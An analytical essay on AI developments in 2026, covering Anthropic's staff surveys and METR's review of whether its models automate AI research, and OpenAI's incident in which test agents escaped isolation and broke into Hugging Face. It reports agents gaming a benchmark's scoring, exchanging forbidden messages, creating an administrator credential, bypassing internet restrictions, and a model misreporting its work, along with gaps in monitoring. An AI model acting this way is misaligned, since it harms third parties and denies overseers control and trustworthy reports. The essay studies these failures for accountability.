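Google designs its own AI chips, uses them to train its Gemini models, and sells them to Anthropic, a direct competitor. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, blamed "poor compute allocation" and staff departures for the decline of Google's AI lab. The firm thought Google's cloud business had won the internal competition for chips. It estimated that more than 20% of the chips shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic.

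That estimate doesn't show how many chips Google's own researchers asked for or received, and SemiAnalysis published no internal record of the allocation. Thomas Kurian, who runs the cloud business, explained the sales differently, saying that selling chips to other labs brings in money for Google's own research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company was renting outside capacity for about six months at a time to serve very large customers. He said the short-term cost could be very high, but the contracts would pay off over several years.

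Google might keep all its chips for itself if it were sure its own models would win. It may be less sure than that, or it may want to earn money whichever developer wins.

### Whether spending reveals belief

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel took developers' spending on training AI to use Excel as a sign that they didn't expect it to learn on the job soon. He saw the same sign in robotics, where companies collect examples of folding laundry in a thousand homes because they have no machine that learns the way a person does.

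Patel expected developers to reply that they were first building an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make a general learner. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for decades. He also thought the purchases didn't fit this plan, because an automated researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

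Teaching models office skills such as making slides may help fund the development of a general learner, though. Amodei told Patel that a company that spent all its compute on training would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or buy compute for the following year. A developer that expects a general learner in two years still needs revenue until then, and office customers will pay for Excel skills now.

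Even much larger companies were finding it harder to raise money. According to Stratechery, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon borrowed $194 billion in 2026 up to 7 July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. In February, investors offered to buy five times as many bonds as were for sale, but by the summer this had fallen to less than twice as many. An executive who was certain about AI would still have to convince lenders, so low spending may reflect the lenders' doubts and not the executive's.

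A developer may also buy training in office skills as a hedge, which weakens the argument further. Suppose the training costs 1, earns 4 if no general learner arrives, and earns nothing if one does. It is then worth buying if the chance that none arrives is above 25%, so an outsider who sees the purchase can conclude only that the developer thinks a general learner is less than 75% likely. If the training would earn back its cost before the general learner arrived, even a developer certain that one was coming would buy it.

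Large orders are also ambiguous evidence of a developer's confidence in a forecast. Shareholders lose only what they invested if a company fails, so they may favour a risk that its lenders and suppliers would refuse. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also invested in it. Observer reports that Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a $26 billion private purchase of its shares. Microsoft had reasons to fund OpenAI in 2019 that did not depend on whether scaling worked.

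Patel's essay makes a stronger objection to Amodei, whose purchasing argument assumes that AI will spread slowly. Patel called slow adoption an excuse for capabilities that AI still lacks. He argued that skilled immigrants join an economy quickly, and that an AI as able as a person would do so more easily, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. If Patel is right, a developer that expects human-level AI in 2027 should expect the revenue soon afterwards, and Amodei's caution about revenue would reflect doubt about the technology.

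Businesses took up Claude much faster in the first quarter than Anthropic had planned, which gives Patel's argument some support. But they were buying more of a product that many already used, mostly for work such as coding. The immigrants in Patel's argument join organisations that already know how to employ people, whereas handing whole jobs to AI would require employers to change who is responsible for the work. A hospital or a bank might do that slowly even with an excellent model.

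The terms of a contract are probably better evidence of what a developer expects than its size. Anthropic agreed to make minimum payments to Amazon until 2036, which would be hard to justify if it expected demand to collapse in a few years. It could leave its contract with SpaceXAI from 2027, which suggests that it was less sure how much computing power it would need in the near term, though these may have been the only terms on offer.

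Amodei also told Patel that he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions in 2028 and reach the trillions two years later.

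## February to September 2026: staff surveys as evidence about capability

Chip orders are only indirect evidence of what a developer expects from its models. In February 2026, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sought more direct evidence by asking sixteen of its technical staff whether the model could do a junior colleague's job. It had surveyed staff about earlier models too, but this time their answers were its main evidence for ruling out a capability.

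### Why the tests stopped helping

To reach the capability threshold, a model had to be able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Staff had tried to rule this out with short research tasks. Any model that failed them was clearly below the threshold, but passing didn't show that a model could do the whole job, which includes weeks of work on vague problems. Such work is hard to build into a test with automatic scoring.

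Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks. One was to rewrite a kernel, a low-level program for an AI chip, to make it run faster. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), but less than half that with the standard one. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing tools were limiting the model's performance. Yet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, Opus 4.6 solved only about 21 of 45 harder problems, just under the pass mark for a lower threshold.

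Staff also worked under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the tests and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own assessment, but found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had done so.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

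| First answer | Number of staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers inconsistent with that view. Some doubted, for example, that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

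That result was wrong by one person, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and the other had given no usable answer.

Checking contradictory answers is sensible, but Anthropic checked only those that implied the model was dangerous. If one of the eleven sceptics had misread the question, the check would not have caught it. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them, but it thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

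The form may have influenced how staff answered. Its title referred to the safety level that crossing the threshold would trigger, and staff were told at the start that their answers were a main input to the decision. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Anthropic had deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, who know a model best but whose work may be unusually easy to automate. The sixteen estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the junior job and had seen it finish a week's work in under a day with some guidance. They also said that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases.

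### What "below 50%" leaves open

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A safeguard that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 is worth adding if the probability is above 5%.

| What a respondent privately believes | Answer on the form | Is the safeguard worth adding? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Unlikely | No |
| 10% | Unlikely | Yes |
| 45% | Unlikely | Yes |

The result would have been the same whether sixteen people all thought the chance was 45% or all thought it was 1%. Every respondent could even have answered "unlikely" and still wanted the safeguard.

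The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked sixteen people at random and all of them had said no, as many as 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed (at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.83^16 is about 5%). Based on the first answers, 5 out of 16, the share who disagreed could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. These figures describe only what staff believe, which may be wrong.

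To see how much their errors matter, suppose Anthropic starts with a 20% probability that the model has the ability. Suppose also that staff would unanimously say "unlikely" 90% of the time if the model lacked the ability and 30% of the time if it had it. After a unanimous "unlikely", the probability is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

To bring the probability that the model had the ability down to 1%, a unanimous staff survey would have to be about 25 times as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it. METR doubted that staff were nearly that reliable, especially about what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. METR (2026) had found in experiments with open-source software developers that people's estimates of how much AI sped them up could be quite unreliable. Among newly recruited developers, METR measured a difference of only 4%, with a range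 that included no effect, but it may have missed the people and tasks that AI helps most.

### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it found the evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented in its first risk report. Its own tests of the model reassured it, as did the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model, because that evidence depended on the release.

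METR also thought Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up greatly without any model replacing a researcher. METR recommended adding an answer option such as "<1% chance", surveying more people in neutral language, and tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but allowed publication without redactions.

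The survey's weakness mattered less because Anthropic had allowed for being wrong. It called its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross it. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, and it already had the required security in place. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might not get the next big decision right.

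### Mythos Preview and the evidence of daily use

That decision came within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6, and under its rewritten policy Anthropic now had to judge whether the model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but it didn't do so, possibly because METR had sent its draft objections two weeks earlier.

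Before any follow-up, 31% of respondents thought Opus 4.6 could do the job or soon would, and 28% thought the same of Mythos. The samples are tiny and the wording changed, but a survey that gives such similar results for two very unequal models probably isn't measuring capability very well. Respondents may have raised their standard for what the job involves as the models improved.

Anthropic relied mainly on a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The officer concluded that Mythos did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, so it published some examples of failures:

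- Mythos wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding errors, even after asking it to check its facts.
- It gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own programming interface worked, when a single test would have settled the question (and eventually did).
- While speeding up a program, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

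The examples don't show how often Mythos failed, and Anthropic chose them partly because they were easy to share. They do suggest that better scaffolding wouldn't quickly fix such faults, since several full-time staff had been working on them for months. Outside testers found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Mythos rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it was poor at judging its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions.

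### A bend in the trend

Anthropic also began to track how fast its models were improving. It adapted an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a standard version of the method, the expected score on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise. If a is 1, a model 4 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 5 points above scores 99.3%. An easy benchmark therefore barely distinguishes the two. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos, so the saturation that had spoiled the research tasks also made this measure less certain.

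Anthropic staff fitted one line to the earlier models' scores and another to the later models' scores, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Depending on where they split the earlier models from the later ones, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Because progress had accelerated, Anthropic couldn't use this result to rule out acceleration caused by AI, and had to argue instead that AI wasn't the cause.

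Anthropic said it had interviewed the people behind the advances, who had received little help from the models available at the time. It did not disclose the details. Staff also investigated several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution and found the contributions smaller than claimed. Anthropic admitted that it had looked into only the positive claims, which could bias the findings in the same way as its follow-ups to the February survey.

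It also pointed out that earlier models had helped to build Mythos, so even an acceleration due to AI would not show what Mythos itself could do. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, thought the opposite conclusion followed, because if weaker models had already sped up research, Mythos should speed it up more. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, an explanation that does not depend on AI speeding up research.

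### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic had much clearer evidence about hacking, because an attack on a program either works or it doesn't. In testing, Mythos found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give access to the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws.

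Anthropic's policy did not require this. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, the company chose to act because of concerns about misuse, but it had working attacks as evidence, while OpenAI had acted mostly on fear. In one test, staff gave models crash reports from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn the underlying bugs into attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work, while Mythos succeeded reliably. Outside testers reported that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

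The same document also contained evidence for those who thought the alarm excessive. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and almost every successful attack used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. The simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders. Mythos failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

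These limits reduce the danger to well-defended organisations more than to others. The testers had built their networks around faults common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and Mythos was still improving when it reached their limit on computing. When Anthropic removed the two most-exploited Firefox bugs, Mythos still outperformed the older models. A restricted release also probably cost Anthropic less than it would have a year earlier or later, because the company lacked the computing power that spring to serve its existing customers.

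### What fourfold productivity would mean

Anthropic had also asked staff how much more productive Mythos made them than working without AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic said it took this figure seriously, but that the effect on overall progress was less than twofold because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

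Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. A person might say "fourfold" because today's tasks would take four times as long without AI, but they might do some of those tasks only because AI has made them quick. And if an engineer spends half the week coding and half in meetings, and AI makes coding eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, so the engineer is only 1.8 times faster overall. In its own survey that spring, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed of people's work and the value of their output.

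Redwood preferred to ask how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Its low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times. If it learned that the true figure was four times, it would cut its median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

Redwood also disputed the claim that doubling progress would take ten times the uplift. It attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to bigger training runs. With the compute for experiments held constant, its estimate of the pace of progress is

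pace = (2/3) × u^w + 1/3

where u is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work and w is the weight of human work relative to experiments. Redwood's best guess for w is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Weight (w) | Pace if u = 1.55 | Pace if u = 4 | Value of u that doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

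Under all of these assumptions, doubling the pace of progress takes far less than a fortyfold speed-up. With the highest weight, a true fourfold speed-up would already have put Anthropic past its threshold. Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic might have meant only that its survey would give a figure of 40 by the time progress doubled, since the survey might mostly reflect the mood of staff.

METR asked for a larger survey sample, while Redwood cared more about hearing from employees who understood exactly what each kind of uplift meant and had thought about forecasting, even if they weren't typical. Redwood's approach is probably better for judging the effect on the whole company, because if people interpret a question differently, surveying a hundred of them instead of sixteen doesn't make the average more meaningful. But the people who think most about AI forecasting may also share the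 same assumptions.

### Code, an index and a doubling

Later in 2026 Anthropic published measures that didn't depend on how staff felt. In the second quarter its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implied coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with him.

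In September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that automation could be nearly complete by the end of 2027, but six months is a short record for such a forecast.

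Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report still described the company's research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, found that the company still rated this risk "low" but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and gave a figure of 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5.

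Anthropic invited METR to check its claim. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, higher than in the Haiku card because METR included unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

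Meanwhile, staff estimates had risen much faster than the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the two most recent figures, which come from informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

| Model | How much more productive staff felt | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | 2 times (median) | No figure |
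| Mythos Preview (April) | About 4 times | Less than doubled (Anthropic) |
| Mythos 5 (mid-2026) | About 6 times | Less than doubled (Anthropic) |
| Best internal model (October) | About 12 times | About doubled (METR) |

These figures allow a rough test of April's forecasts. Anthropic had expected the pace of progress to double when uplift reached about 40 times, but METR found it had roughly doubled when staff reported an uplift of 12 times. Anthropic's estimate therefore looks too reassuring, even if the survey measured only staff's impressions. Under Redwood's formula, with its best-guess weight, a true twelvefold speed-up would nearly triple the pace of progress rather than double it, so the surveys probably overstated the real effect. The critics had also underestimated the acceleration. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this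 year, and thezvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends partly on how the threshold is worded. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of a doubling. But under the July version of the policy, a doubling counts if automation is a plausible cause, and staff need only expect the doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company's August denial covered events only up to 15 July. After that date, Anthropic finished training two of the three newest models that METR examined. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic notified regulators that it had met the threshold.

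Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the company's heavy redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The redactions removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can check METR's criticism of the sixteen-person survey, but they have to take METR's better-informed November estimate largely on trust.

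## Summer 2026: staff warnings, agent break-ins and pauses

While Anthropic was surveying its staff about what its models could do, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Some months later, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

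Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) revealed the exchange in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article of 29 September. The reporters had seen the employees' messages, so the warning is fairly well documented. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards rests on the workers' anonymous accounts. The article does not name or quote the executives who replied, but employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

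Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also conceded "a need to move faster". The article quotes no denial that the exchange took place.

The executives' reply was about the schedule, so it doesn't show whether they thought the employees were wrong. They may have accepted that the tests carried some risk and judged it worth taking. Monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%, which would probably have been a smaller setback than losing two weeks of training, as OpenAI did after the break-in. But in the spring the executives knew only about the overhead. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings the executives received that year, or how many proved groundless.

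Outsiders who reported flaws also got a mixed reception. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

### What OpenAI had forecast

By late 2025, OpenAI was already assuming that each new model might reach the High level for cybersecurity. It said a model at that level can build working attacks that use previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or industrial plant. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026. It gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July break-in.

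OpenAI's capability forecast, made more than six months ahead, was therefore about right. But the company's framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, an approach that suits dangers arising from customers' use of a model. Most of the activity in July came from an internal research model, about as large as Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release, so staff never had to settle what safeguards it would need for a launch. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by the security news site CyberScoop, the company had trained this model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", and only a few staff used it.

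### The signs before the break-in

The models were running as agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

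On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they describe several moments at which staff could have acted sooner:

| Date | Sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw forbidden messages between agents, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what these messages meant |
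| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service | The security team repaired the service, and tests resumed within days |
| 19 July | A second alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

The observation in May did not reach the right people, much as Boisjoly's objection to the Challenger launch never reached Aldrich. The alert on 27 June did reach staff who could stop the test, but they decided that the activity was not dangerous enough to justify stopping it.

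OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for the most severe alerts, so staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had counted as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the test, even with the same people looking at the same evidence. The rule will also stop some harmless tests, which is worth accepting if a pause does little harm compared with a break-in.

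OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its summary than in its technical report. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have".

### What the reviews found misjudged

OpenAI had misjudged which work needed monitoring. It explained on 18 August that before July it had monitored the reasoning of models in internal use and in its large training runs, because it considered these the riskiest. It did not run these monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. It had also left off the safeguards it gives customers, because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do. OpenAI was therefore watching models it had asked to attack software less closely than it watched its own programmers' coding assistants. According to the Times's description of their emails, the two employees had warned about this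 gap.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because staff used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor before testing it on the incident's records. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

OpenAI had also failed to predict what its models would do when they got stuck. Before July, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and as they kept trying, some turned to riskier methods.

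OpenAI already had data that could have supported such a forecast. Staff later reviewed the records of a training run that had helped produce the internal model and found that cheating and forbidden communication had become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are based on what a model can do, so even an accurate rating would not have shown how likely the model was to abandon its assigned task and attack something else.

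OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They took no payment, and they studied about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their work. About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to get the answers within hours and kept going. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so that the cheating would pass, though press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI says that its version of the test did not include the check the agents were worried about, so they gained nothing.

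OpenAI limited the independent review to 7–13 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agreement also excluded the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response, and the reviewers, METR and Redwood, did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their remit excluded the observation in May, the decision on 27 June and the emails to executives. The main public sources on why nobody acted sooner are OpenAI's own account and the unnamed employees cited by the Times. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, which might show how hard it had pushed them to succeed.

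### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI was still investigating the break-in when tests of its next big model, Astra, showed large gains in hacking ability. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI announced this the next day, after only a few days of results, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The company said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios reports that on 19 July a model from the same family created an administrator's credential for itself inside OpenAI's systems.

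A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI looked for evidence that would settle whether its model was Critical.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws during training. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then gave it a hardened browser and operating system, and it turned unknown flaws in both into working attacks.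 On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model it had given that rating.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards against biological weapons without ever finding out whether their models were dangerous. With Astra, the precaution gave staff time to gather evidence on a question they had been unsure about. The rating still required some judgement, because the definition includes the word "many" for the number of systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not mention any disagreement among staff about the rating in its posts.

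If the rating was too strict, it mostly harmed legitimate users. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The company warned that the safeguards might flag harmless work and slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI could have avoided some of the delay by preparing earlier. It had planned for High models, but only six months after it first treated a model as High, it could no longer rule out that one was Critical. The stricter controls weren't ready, so it had to stop work while staff built them. Anthropic was better prepared in May 2025, when it could launch Claude Opus 4 with filters it had spent months developing.

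### Relying on Astra's safeguards

The decision to release Astra also depended on a judgement that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. A single attempt would therefore succeed about a fifth as often as with Sol. A persistent attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI has other filters to catch requests that the model accepts.

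OpenAI also built a test based on the July break-in, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems when a task was too hard. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but staff had designed the test around a failure they already understood. Its true rate may also be above zero, since even after 100 tests without an attempt the rate could be as high as 3%.

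OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date" based on such results. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI researchers had begun complaining that Astra did poor work on safety tasks, a problem this test could not have revealed.

### Five pauses

OpenAI stopped work several times that summer and autumn, for different reasons:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the break-in | Research use of its best models where they could run code or reach the internet | The break-in |
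| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | Astra's test results |
| For two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in and Astra's results |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and Astra's results |
| From late September | Training of its most advanced models | An agent that got round the new internet restrictions |

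The pause on 7 August was the only one based solely on a capability assessment. Each of the others followed misbehaviour by an agent, so executives no longer had to weigh a prediction against a launch date. OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", the kind of disruption that the executives had reportedly refused to accept in the spring.

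The September pause also shows that OpenAI's forecasts about its own safeguards could be wrong. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place. About four weeks later it disclosed that an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A retrospective review found other unnoticed cases of forbidden internet access. The agent may not have come from the restarted run, and questioning a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company. OpenAI stopped training this time, whereas in June staff had let the test continue.

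Some critics thought OpenAI still put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In a post by thezvi, the security researcher Sean Heelan says OpenAI's position is that training must go ahead and that it will try to minimise incidents. He thinks OpenAI should first guarantee that its models won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the lab's problem. thezvi would accept some damage if OpenAI could pay for it in full, but not if an accident could be catastrophic.

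### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched that month. Named people explained the decision this time, unlike in the spring. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

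In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at not giving up. Persistence makes an agent more useful to customers, but it had also been a cause of the July break-in.

According to thezvi's paraphrase, Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, and that OpenAI wasn't shipping the model because it wouldn't have been good for users. The Journal called the decision one of the clearest signs that misbehaving agents could hold the industry back. Both descriptions can be true, since a model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a safety risk. Altman also had a reason to make the decision sound routine, because OpenAI had just paused its most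 advanced training and faced questions from several state attorneys general.

The Journal reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, so here staff objected and the release did not go ahead. The researchers could show that the new model scored worse than the old one, an advantage over the expert testers whose doubts OpenAI overrode in April 2025, when it had no test for flattery.

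OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and the day after the announcement OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI hoped to reuse the shelved model's pretraining and repeat only the reinforcement learning. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its researchers objected to a model for which it had no substitute.

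### Break-ins at other developers

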